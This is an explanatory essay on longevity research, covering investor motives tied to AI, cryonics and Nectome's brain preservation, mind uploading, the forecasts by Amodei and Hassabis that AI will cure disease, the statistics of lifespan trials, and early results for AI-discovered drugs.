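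Unity's first big test was in osteoarthritis of the knee. In 2020 it reported that, in a trial of 183 patients, a single injection of its drug had relieved pain no better than a placebo injection after 12 weeks. Unity then tested a second drug for eye disease. One trial in diabetic eye disease gave encouraging results, but the drug failed to match standard treatment in a trial for macular degeneration. In 2025 it also missed the main goal of another trial in diabetic eye disease. Unity had run short of money, and its board decided that year to close the company.

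Senescent cells may still be harmful. Unity tried two drugs in a few diseases, and a single injection into a knee may not have removed enough of the cells. No trial tested whether clearing them throughout the body slows aging. Still, Unity's well-funded attempt to turn a striking result in mice into a treatment failed. Reprogramming is now at the stage senescent-cell drugs had reached before 2020, with good animal results and very little human data. Investors have moved on, and Silicon Canals says reprogramming has displaced these drugs as the field's favorite idea.

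### What an investment reveals

Several of these backers have a stake in frontier AI. Google founded Calico in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014 (Buntz, 2026, *Google Cloud’s Shweta Maniar on moving life-sciences AI from research to reality*). Amazon, which Bezos founded and still chairs, has invested billions in the AI company Anthropic. Thiel backed OpenAI at its launch in 2015 and invested early in DeepMind. Armstrong has no comparable tie, though some of NewLimit's other investors do. Thrive Capital is a major investor in OpenAI, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta's effort to build superintelligence in 2025.

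Some of these people may be afraid of dying and hope AI will save them. Exame (2026), summarizing an analysis in *Nature*, lists personal health concerns and an interest in new technology among the reasons technology billionaires fund medical research. But ordinary profit explains a lot of the money. NewLimit argues that the market for aging medicines is orders of magnitude larger than for conventional drugs, because nearly everyone ages. Its investors include the venture arm of the drug company Eli Lilly, which presumably wants new drugs to sell. Founders Fund invests other people's money and has to seek a return. Philanthropy is another possible motive, particularly for the Milners, who invested in Altos through a foundation.

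The size of an investment is some evidence of how much a person wants the result, but only relative to their wealth. Even if Bezos had supplied all $3 billion for Altos, it would have been less than 2 percent of his fortune of around $200 billion. Altman's investment in Retro took a far larger share of what he could readily spend. People can also want a cure for aging without funding one. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has called aging a "very solvable problem" (Fortune, 2026), but he is not known as a major funder of longevity companies.

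Investing in longevity can also be a hedge for people who think AGI could be decades away. Someone sure that AGI will cure aging in the 2030s has little reason to fund biotechnology that might take until the 2040s. When Armstrong and his partners founded NewLimit in 2021, they expected to need more than a decade to reach human trials, which may mean they weren't counting on AGI to cure aging first.

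The hedge makes sense even for people who are quite confident about AGI, however. Let $q$ be the chance that AGI cures aging in time for the investor. Suppose that $100 million would add one percentage point to the chance of a cure without AGI, and that a cure is worth 1,400 years. If the investment helps only when AGI doesn't arrive in time, the expected gain is

$$(1-q) \times 0.01 \times 1400 \text{ years}.$$

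That comes to 7 years if $q$ is 50 percent and 1.4 years if $q$ is 90 percent. Many billionaires would pay $100 million for an extra 1.4 years. At 99 percent the gain falls to about seven weeks, and the investment starts to look poor. The one percentage point is a guess, and probably a generous one, but the gain shrinks as $q$ rises whatever the figure. An investment made for this reason mainly shows that the investor isn't certain AGI will come in time.

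Investors also have reasons to put in more money if AGI is close. An advanced AI would still need data on human cells and ways to get treatments into them, and a company that had both could become very valuable. An older investor might want a few extra healthy years to be alive when AGI arrives, much as de Grey thought early treatments would keep people alive until better ones came along.

Recent investment fits these reasons better than it fits the hedge. NewLimit raised its largest round in 2026, with money from several people and funds that are also investing heavily in AI. If investors saw AGI as a replacement for slow biotechnology, their interest should have fallen as AI improved.

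## Cryonics, brain preservation and uploading

People who expect to die before longevity medicine arrives can pay for cryonics instead. Cryonics providers preserve a legally dead person at very low temperature and hope that future technology will repair the body or recover the mind. The idea dates from the 1960s, but few people have tried it. The two largest providers, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years, according to Max Harms's *Nectome*, an April 2026 account of a newer company.

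No one knows how to revive any of them. Whether anyone ever could depends first on how much of the brain survives the procedure.

### Standard cryonics

Cold preserves tissue by slowing chemistry. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that reactions run half as fast for every 10°C drop. By that rule, reactions at −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, run about ten million times slower than at body temperature, so one second's worth of decay would take about four months. But ice crystals crush cells during cooling. Providers therefore fill the blood vessels with cryoprotectant, a medical antifreeze that lets the tissue set like glass without forming ice, in a process called vitrification.

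*A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (2026) describes a well-planned case. Stephen Coles, a UCLA professor who studied aging, was dying of pancreatic cancer in 2014 and moved to a hospice in Arizona to be near Alcor. After his legal death, a team restarted his circulation with a machine that compresses the chest, gave him drugs to prevent clotting and cooled him in ice water. They replaced his blood with a solution for preserving organs. At Alcor, surgeons removed his head and pumped cryoprotectant through it, and a pathologist took out the brain. Coles had died at about ten in the morning, and by dinnertime his brain was in storage at −140°C.

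The cryoprotectant also damages the brain. Alcor's solution, M22, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, and water can leave the brain faster than cryoprotectant can enter, so the brain loses half its weight or more. Andrew McKenzie, a brain-preservation researcher, notes in *Honey, I shrunk the brain* that practitioners currently take this shrinkage as a good sign, because it means the cryoprotectant got in.

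Nobody knows what the shrinkage does to the connections between neurons. An electron microscope can still show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, but the tissue is so compressed that researchers can't follow a neuron's branches through it. Greg Fahy of 21st Century Medicine, the company that developed M22, published the closest look so far in a 2026 preprint. His team partly reversed the shrinkage in rabbit brains, and the neurons then looked more normal. When the team diluted the M22 further, some neurons burst. The team says it has solved this problem but hasn't yet published the data.

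Fahy's team also examined samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. According to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the cells were mostly intact and showed no sign of ice damage. Partial dilution restored the neurons' normal shapes. McKenzie points out that the team checked the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which is too coarse to show whether the connections between neurons survived.

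Some living tissue has worked again after vitrification. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reports that thin slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, stayed viable. Nematode worms have kept learned behavior after cold storage and revival, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with that experiment, notes that no independent group has replicated it. Both results are far from reviving a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons compared with the worm's 300 or so.

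### Fixing the brain before cooling it

To study fine structure, neuroscientists preserve it with aldehydes, chemicals that bind proteins together and hold the parts of each cell in place. Aurelia Song, who had studied computer science at MIT, saw that this could solve the shrinkage problem. She joined 21st Century Medicine and worked with Fahy on aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines the two methods.

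The procedure starts with glutaraldehyde, which Song pumps through the blood vessels to fix the tissue. With the structure locked in place, she has time to add the antifreeze ethylene glycol gradually, over several hours. The brain then goes into storage at −135°C, according to IBTimes UK's *Cryogenically frozen rabbit brain returned 'near-perfectly' from preservation*. (The headline is misleading, because a fixed brain can't resume working when someone warms it up.)

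Fixation preserves the brain's wiring and holds most of the proteins in place, but it ends all activity and lets the electrical and chemical gradients run down, so short-term memories are probably lost. There is decent evidence that long-term memories don't depend on constant activity. *Structural brain preservation* notes that surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain falls electrically silent, and that these patients wake with their memories and personality largely intact. Reviving a fixed brain would mean either undoing an enormous number of chemical links or reading the structure and rebuilding it in another form. The method therefore suits people who expect to be uploaded more than it suits people who want their old body back.

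The best evidence for the quality of Song's method is that it won the Brain Preservation Foundation's small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and its large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the foundation in 2010 and offered $100,000 for a method that kept every connection in a mammal's brain traceable and would probably keep them that way for a century. He meant the prize partly as a challenge to cryonics companies, whose images didn't look to him like well-preserved tissue.

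Song describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched her preserve both animals over three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and scanned the samples himself at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometers, fine enough to follow neurons to their synapses, which are about 100 nanometers wide. No one can image a whole brain in that much detail, so he took random samples from many regions. He and a second judge, Sebastian Seung of Princeton, traced neurons through the images and agreed that she had won.

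The test of the brains' structure was demanding, but no one tried to read a memory out of either brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* acknowledges that nobody has yet validated that preserved brains contain useful information such as memories. Song also started the procedure while the animals were unconscious but alive, which the law doesn't allow for people.

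### Delay after death

Without oxygen, the cells that line the brain's capillaries swell and clots form. Harms writes that after about 15 minutes at normal temperature, surgeons can't pump fluid into most of the brain. Rapid cooling delays this, but he thinks most cryonics clients are preserved more than a day after legal death. Many also had poor circulation for hours or days while dying.

Song originally hoped that preservation could begin up to two hours after death. She tested this on a 46-year-old man who had died of ALS and donated his body to research, starting about 90 minutes after his death. She considers the result the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but parts of it received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that the connections could not be traced even in the better parts. Song now puts the limit at twelve minutes, based on experiments on rats.

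McKenzie disagrees that a failure to trace the wiring proves the information is gone, though he regards successful tracing as proof of good preservation. Each neuron contains its own combination of molecules, and a future method might use these to match up broken branches. He may be right, but nobody has demonstrated the method on a damaged brain, and it can't help where the tissue has dissolved. Buyers of standard cryonics are therefore relying heavily on the possibility of future repair.

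### Nectome

Song and Michael McCanna founded Nectome to bring the prize-winning method to people. In 2018 they took it through Y Combinator, the startup program that Altman then ran. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported that 25 people, including Altman, had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. Nectome planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anesthetize them and pump in the chemicals while they were still alive. Altman told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," a line that Fortune (2018) repeated.

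Fortune quoted a critic who called reanimation or simulation "an abjectly false hope". Within weeks the MIT Media Lab ended a research subcontract with Nectome, as Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. MIT's statement, which Startups Magazine reproduces, gave two scientific reasons, both of which still hold: neuroscientists didn't know whether any method preserved all the molecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness.

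Altman's $10,000 deposit shows that he took uploading seriously at 32, but little more, since the sum was trivial for him and refundable.

Nectome spent the next several years adapting the method so that it could begin after death. Song launched the result in March 2026 with a post called *Less Dead*. Because of the twelve-minute limit, Nectome accepts only people whose deaths are planned, in practice those who are terminally ill and use Oregon's assisted-dying law. Two doctors must agree that the person has less than six months to live. The person drinks the prescribed drugs in a house that Nectome runs, with family nearby. It can take most of an hour before a nurse pronounces death. The surgical team then opens the chest, washes out the blood and pumps fixative through the whole body, followed by cryoprotectant. The family can still hold an open-casket funeral before the body goes into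 a freezer at −32°C.

Song has shown that this can work in animals. In one pig, her team finished the surgery in four and a half minutes, and the wiring in the sampled tissue appeared traceable. Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants on risks to humanity's future, checked her work at her invitation. He watched her wait five minutes after a rat's heart had stopped and then preserve its brain. He chose slices at random, took them to a laboratory at Berkeley for imaging, and concluded with the help of neuroscientists he had consulted independently that the wiring was traceable. He then recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

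That result came from one rat, and the pigs were young and healthy. Song also hadn't killed the pigs with the drugs that people in Oregon drink to end their lives. A dying person may have clogged arteries, or may have failing circulation for hours before death. Harms thinks there is a 45 percent chance that full perfusion will prove impossible in at least a quarter of human cases.

The evidence on long-term storage is also thin. Song kept half of the rat's brain at 60°C for twelve hours, and it looked as good as the half she had kept cold. By the rule that reactions halve in speed with every 10°C drop, that is equivalent to about ten months at −32°C. This supports storage for long enough to cover transport and a funeral, but Song claims that bodies will last for centuries. The rule is crude and may understate the benefit of cold, so the claim could still be true.

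When Harms visited in March 2026, Nectome had not yet preserved a paying human client and was preparing for its first commercial job, a dog. It charged $250,000 per person, with an early price of $100,000. A $20,000 card gave buyers a discount that grew until preservation became free after ten years. Harms estimates that the company was spending at least $1 million a year and had started 2026 with about $750,000. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, an essay from later that year, still said that Nectome did not provide the service.

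Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon offers a cheaper alternative, chemical fixation of the brain, which its *Services* page lists at $45,000. It accepts people who have been dead for days, and had preserved 21 people by the time Harms wrote. It concedes that it can't yet reliably preserve the connections throughout a whole human brain.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Their central question was whether a brain successfully preserved with Song's original method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

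The median answer was a 41 percent chance, but few people gave an answer near that. Answers clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent, so the median mostly reflects how many people were in each group. The memory specialists were more doubtful, with a median of 30 percent compared with 50 percent for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

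The disagreement is partly about how the brain stores memories. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, but respondents didn't agree on how much finer detail someone would need to read a memory. If a memory also depends on the state of particular molecules inside a synapse, a map of the connections won't be enough, although fixation may preserve many of those molecules too.

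Respondents also estimated the probability that someone could in theory use the preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 percent, which is odd because a working emulation requires far more information than decoding a few memories. Either respondents thought that memory survives as a whole or not at all, or they were giving rough guesses. Guessing seems likely to explain part of the result, since several respondents described their answers as speculation.

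Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have made it less likely to attract people already keen on brain preservation. But two of the three authors have ties to the field. Emil Kendziorra runs the cryonics company Tomorrow Bio, and McKenzie has worked for a preservation provider in Oregon. The bigger limitation is that respondents were told to assume ideal preservation, so the 41 percent figure doesn't apply to a brain that spent a day without oxygen.

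Doctors are more skeptical. In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and other colleagues surveyed 334 American physicians, according to epocrates. The physicians' median estimate of the chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival was 25.5 percent. Most physicians have no special knowledge of how memory works, so the survey is better evidence of how the medical profession would receive the idea than of whether it is true.

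### From a preserved brain to an upload

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. First, a machine scans the preserved brain by shaving it into extremely thin layers and imaging each one with an electron microscope, destroying the brain in the process. Software then follows every neuron from layer to layer and marks its synapses to produce a connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring.

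A connectome is not yet a working model. Each neuron also needs rules for how it responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is and how the synapses change as the brain learns. The simplest common rule treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with input:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_0) + I(t).$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_0$ its resting level, $\tau$ the time the voltage takes to leak back to rest, and $I(t)$ the input from other neurons. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Real neurons are much more complicated and differ from each other.

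This simple rule has nevertheless produced some recognizable behavior in a fruit fly model. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and his colleagues modeled every neuron in it with the same leaky rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed also became active.

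In early 2026 the company Eon Systems attached Shiu's model to a simulated body in a simulated environment, and some people announced that Eon had uploaded a fly. Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, calls the result a "partial upload" in the comments on her launch post. She says the program doesn't simulate the neurons in the fly's body. It infers a rough direction of movement from the brain's activity and pushes the body that way, much as a player moves a character in a video game. One commenter objected that this left out the hard part, simulating neurons well enough for the brain to learn. The objection seems right, because feeding is an instinct that any fly's wiring would produce, whereas an upload of a person would have to reproduce what that individual had learned.

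The human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimeter of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger. A 2025 map of a similar volume of mouse cortex included recordings of many of the same neurons from when the mouse was alive, which would help set the rules for each cell in an emulation. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about an emulation built with recordings from the same animal, the median estimate rose from 40 to 62 percent, but nobody can make such recordings across a living human brain.

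The median neuroscientist in that survey expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. A superintelligence might bring those dates forward by a lot, but this would matter to someone in cryonic storage only if the storage would otherwise fail before human emulation became possible.

### Would the copy be the same person?

A perfect emulation of someone would remember their childhood and insist that it was them. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be right.

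People who think a person could survive uploading usually hold that a person is a pattern of memories, character and habits of thought, which could continue in another material. A living body also replaces its atoms over time, and patients whose brains stop showing electrical activity during surgery wake up as the same people. On this view, the gap between death and upload is a longer interruption of the same kind.

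The main difficulty is that a computer can run two copies of a scanned brain. Both would remember the same childhood, but they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be identical to the one who died. A scan might also leave the original brain unharmed. If the original person then died, it is hard to see how the copy's long life would save him. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that copying does break identity, but that identity isn't what matters. He argued that people should care instead about whether someone in the future continues their psychology, which two people could do as well as one.

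In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 54 percent leaned toward the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 percent leaned toward survival. An emulation might also behave correctly but feel nothing, in which case no one would experience the extended life.

Nectome takes no position on whether a person survives uploading and asks each client what they want. Some may refuse uploading altogether, or allow it only after 1,000 others have gone first and liked it. Those earlier uploads can't settle the question, though, because every emulation that ran properly would report having survived, whether or not it had.

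### Who has signed up

Several people in the AI debate have said publicly that they have signed up for cryonics. Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote in 2008 that they had signed up and urged readers to do the same. Thiel said in a 2023 interview that he had signed up more as an ideological statement than because he expected it to work. Harms, who researches AI alignment at the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, is a member of Alcor and bought two of Nectome's discount cards. Altman's 2018 deposit is the clearest case of interest from the head of a leading AI company.

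Cryonics need not be expensive for someone who starts young. Harms took out life insurance that pays $250,000 if he dies before 2042. It costs about $250 a year, on top of Alcor's membership fees. Measured in expected years of life, this looks like very good value. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that the information survives, a 10 percent chance that the provider lasts and somebody revives them, and a 50 percent chance that the revived person is really them. The combined chance is 2 percent, so if revival would give them 1,400 more years, the expected gain is 28 years.

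Yet Harms estimates that providers worldwide preserve fewer than 50 people a year, out of some 63 million who die. Many people have never looked into cryonics, and some have families or religious beliefs that rule it out. Others presumably think the chance is far below 2 percent. But the low numbers also suggest that people value remote centuries of life less than the simple arithmetic implies. A discount rate of 3 percent shrinks the 1,400 years to 33, so the 2 percent chance is worth about eight months, even if the long life begins at once. Anyone who does value the full 1,400 years and trusts preservation has less to lose by waiting for safer AI.

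## Forecasts by Amodei and Hassabis that AI will end disease, and biologists' doubts

For anyone who doesn't trust cryonics, the hope depends on treatments arriving in time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to do 50 to 100 years' worth of biology in 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that disease could end within about a decade. Amodei did research in biology and neuroscience, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

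### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what he calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could run at once, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. His forecast of 5 to 10 years starts when such a system exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

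Many biologists object that AI can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, running them through robots or human staff, and inventing new ways to measure things.

Amodei bases his estimate of the speedup on the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, usually by giving researchers a general way to measure or change living things. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Since most such discoveries don't depend on each other, many groups of AI systems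 could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that AI would make these discoveries at least ten times as fast.

The CRISPR example supports Amodei's forecast less than it seems to. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many unexplained oddities in bacteria, and its importance is clear only in hindsight. A million AI biologists could follow up far more oddities than people can, but each oddity would still require laboratory work. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators did not approve the first treatment using it until late 2023. Much of the time in between went into getting the editor into the right cells, checking that it was safe and running trials.

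Amodei concedes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, good data are scarce, and living systems are hard to predict. He also notes that laws and ethics limit what researchers may do to human volunteers. He is therefore very skeptical that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay, calls his vision inspiring but discusses what limits the speed of biological research.

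Amodei is more optimistic about clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects about a year per drug when the effect is large. But COVID infections were so common in 2020 that Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, took only a few months to record the 170 cases that showed its vaccine worked, whereas most diseases of old age develop far more slowly.

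If a century of progress does fit into a decade, Amodei expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and prevent Alzheimer's, though existing brain damage may be very hard to reverse. He also expects the human lifespan to double to 150, which might bring most people now alive to longevity escape velocity. He thinks mind uploading will probably take longer. As evidence for the doubling, he cites the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, drugs that lengthen the lives of rats, and some turtles' 200-year lifespans. He admits that even if lifespan does double, no one may be able to confirm it within the decade.

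Amodei has repeated the forecast several times. At Davos in January 2025, he said a doubled lifespan might come in 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) and Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) report the same period for curing most diseases. Short versions like these leave out the condition that powerful AI must exist before the 5 to 10 years begin. If the period starts in 2026, it ends between 2031 and 2036, the earliest dates the original essay allowed.

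In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei is more wary of longer lives. He hopes they will be good but lists them among the changes that could go wrong because they come so fast. He also calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on. He sees a path only to "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to work on safety. This argument against slowing down is about competition, so it would be just as strong if AI could do nothing about aging. By September 2026, however, he was calling for the industry to slow down.

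### Hassabis's decade and Isomorphic's drugs

Hassabis made his best-known forecast in April 2025, when CBS News reported his belief that, with AI's help, the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing a drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. In his own post about the interview, he wrote more cautiously that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*.

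His later statements about disease have mostly been looser. In February 2026 he told Fortune that moving drug discovery into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient", a claim about research rather than cures. In May he spoke of curing major diseases within our lifetimes, according to *2030年AGI倒數計時* on the Chinese-language financial news site 鉅亨網. In October he said curing cancer involves "hard things, but not impossible things" (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

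Over the same period he brought his forecast for AGI much closer. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, as he says in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His forecast for the end of disease does not seem to have moved closer too. Perhaps interviewers asked him different questions, or perhaps he has come to think that biology will take a while even after AGI.

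Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs, which came out of DeepMind in 2021, uses AI to design drugs. He still runs it, although in August 2026 he gave up the daily management of DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

Isomorphic's models estimate how a possible drug will fit its target protein and how tightly it will bind, so chemists can make and test only the most promising molecules. In a February 2026 technical report, the company claimed more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. In 2025 Hassabis expected clinical trials by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, later reported that several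 drugs for cancer and immune diseases were in the final studies companies do before asking to test a drug in people.

On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding. It reported "positive preclinical results" and said the money would help move its first programs toward clinical trials. The round brings its total funding to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). A week later, the company had added a partnership with the drug maker Merck but had not yet begun testing in people, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026).

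A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development. The larger problem is that Hassabis's decade ends in 2035. If the first volunteer takes an Isomorphic drug in early 2027, and trials and approval take the usual six to ten years, a successful drug would reach patients between 2033 and 2037. That would be only one drug, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

Designing drugs faster wouldn't be enough to bring about anything like the end of disease by 2035. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years, so the whole process would go only 1.5 times as fast. AI would also have to make trials much shorter or make far more drugs succeed in them.

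### Why curing diseases adds so few years

Ending all the diseases of aging would add only about 17 years, by Ashwin and colleagues' estimate, and ending a single disease would add far less. With the risk of death rising by about 10 percent per year of age, a cure that removes a share $s$ of deaths at every adult age adds roughly

$$\frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln 1.1} \text{ years}.$$

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so ending it would add about three years to life expectancy, the same figure Betts-LaCroix uses to defend Retro's goal. Curing half of all causes of death would add about seven years. Someone cured of cancer at 75 still has a 75-year-old's heart, blood vessels and brain, and the risk from these keeps rising.

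Adding another 75 years this way would require cutting death rates at every age by 99.9 percent. Slowing aging is far more effective. In the same simple model, a 30-year-old with 50 years left would live to about 115 if aging ran at half speed from then on. Living to 150 would require aging at about a third of normal speed. The doubled lifespan that Amodei forecasts therefore depends almost entirely on treating aging, and nobody has yet shown that any drug slows aging in people.

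Amodei's appeal to the past trend in life expectancy isn't enough to support his forecast. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from saving infants and children, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. He acknowledges that slowing aging would be a different task, but thinks science would probably find a way to continue the trend.

The best-known evidence that gains in life expectancy have slowed comes from Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They examined death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by about six and a half years over the period, but overall the gains slowed. Deaths also became concentrated in a narrower range of old ages,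 so each additional year of life expectancy required a larger fall in death rates. The researchers concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100.

Other demographers distrust such ceilings. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, found that the highest life expectancy of women in any country had risen by about two and a half years per decade for 160 years, repeatedly passing supposed limits. The ceiling proposed by Olshansky and colleagues might also be too low. They also make an exception for treatments that markedly slow aging, which Amodei predicts, so their data can't refute his forecast.

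But even the optimistic trend falls well short of doubling lifespans, so someone could accept Amodei's whole compressed century and still reject a lifespan of 150. At two and a half years per decade, a century of progress would add 25 years to life expectancy. At the recent global rate of about three years per decade, 50 to 100 years of progress would add 15 to 30 years, raising world life expectancy from 73 to between 88 and 103.

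### How long a test of lifespan takes

A mouse lives for two or three years, so researchers can give mice a drug and wait for them to die. In people, the number of deaths a trial needs depends on how well the drug works. If a drug multiplies the death rate by $h$ and the trial splits its volunteers equally between drug and placebo, a standard formula gives the number of deaths as

$$D \approx \frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}.$$

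A trial of a drug that cut death rates by a tenth, adding about one year of life, would need some 2,800 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. About 31 percent of 70-year-olds die within ten years, so the trial would take a decade and roughly 9,500 volunteers of that age. For a drug that halved death rates, the same chance of detection would require only 65 deaths, and a trial with 1,000 volunteers would reach that number in under four years.

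Amodei is right that powerful treatments are much quicker to test. But a trial that stops after four years can't show whether the benefit lasts for forty, or whether the treatment causes cancer after fifteen. It also can't confirm a lifespan of 150, since someone who is 80 now won't reach that age for another 70 years. Testing on 30-year-old volunteers would be even slower, because so few of them die in any given year.

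A biomarker of aging is a measurable sign of how far a body has aged, such as a pattern of chemical marks on DNA. If doctors had a reliable one, they could try a drug for six months, measure the change and move on to a better drug. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing missing, and adds that they must be hard to game. A drug might improve the measurement without slowing aging, and a search through thousands of drugs for the best score would tend to find such drugs.

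Drug developers have relied on a misleading biomarker before. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise it. The drug raised HDL considerably, but more patients died on it than on the comparison treatment, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. Before relying on a biomarker of aging, researchers need evidence that when a treatment changes it, people go on to live longer or stay healthier. They can get some of that evidence from blood stored during old trials with known outcomes, but a completely new kind of treatment will probably need at least one long trial.

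### What AI has achieved in medicine so far

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. The usual rate is 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Ten is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense. AI is good at designing molecules that bind tightly and aren't toxic, but those qualities can't help if the drug acts on the wrong protein, as Calico's ALS drug apparently did.

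The most encouraging result is for rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 71 patients whose lungs were becoming scarred. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more than before, on average, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. Only 18 patients received that dose, and the trial mainly tested safety. Early signs of benefit often disappear. In 2025, for example, Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm its early results.

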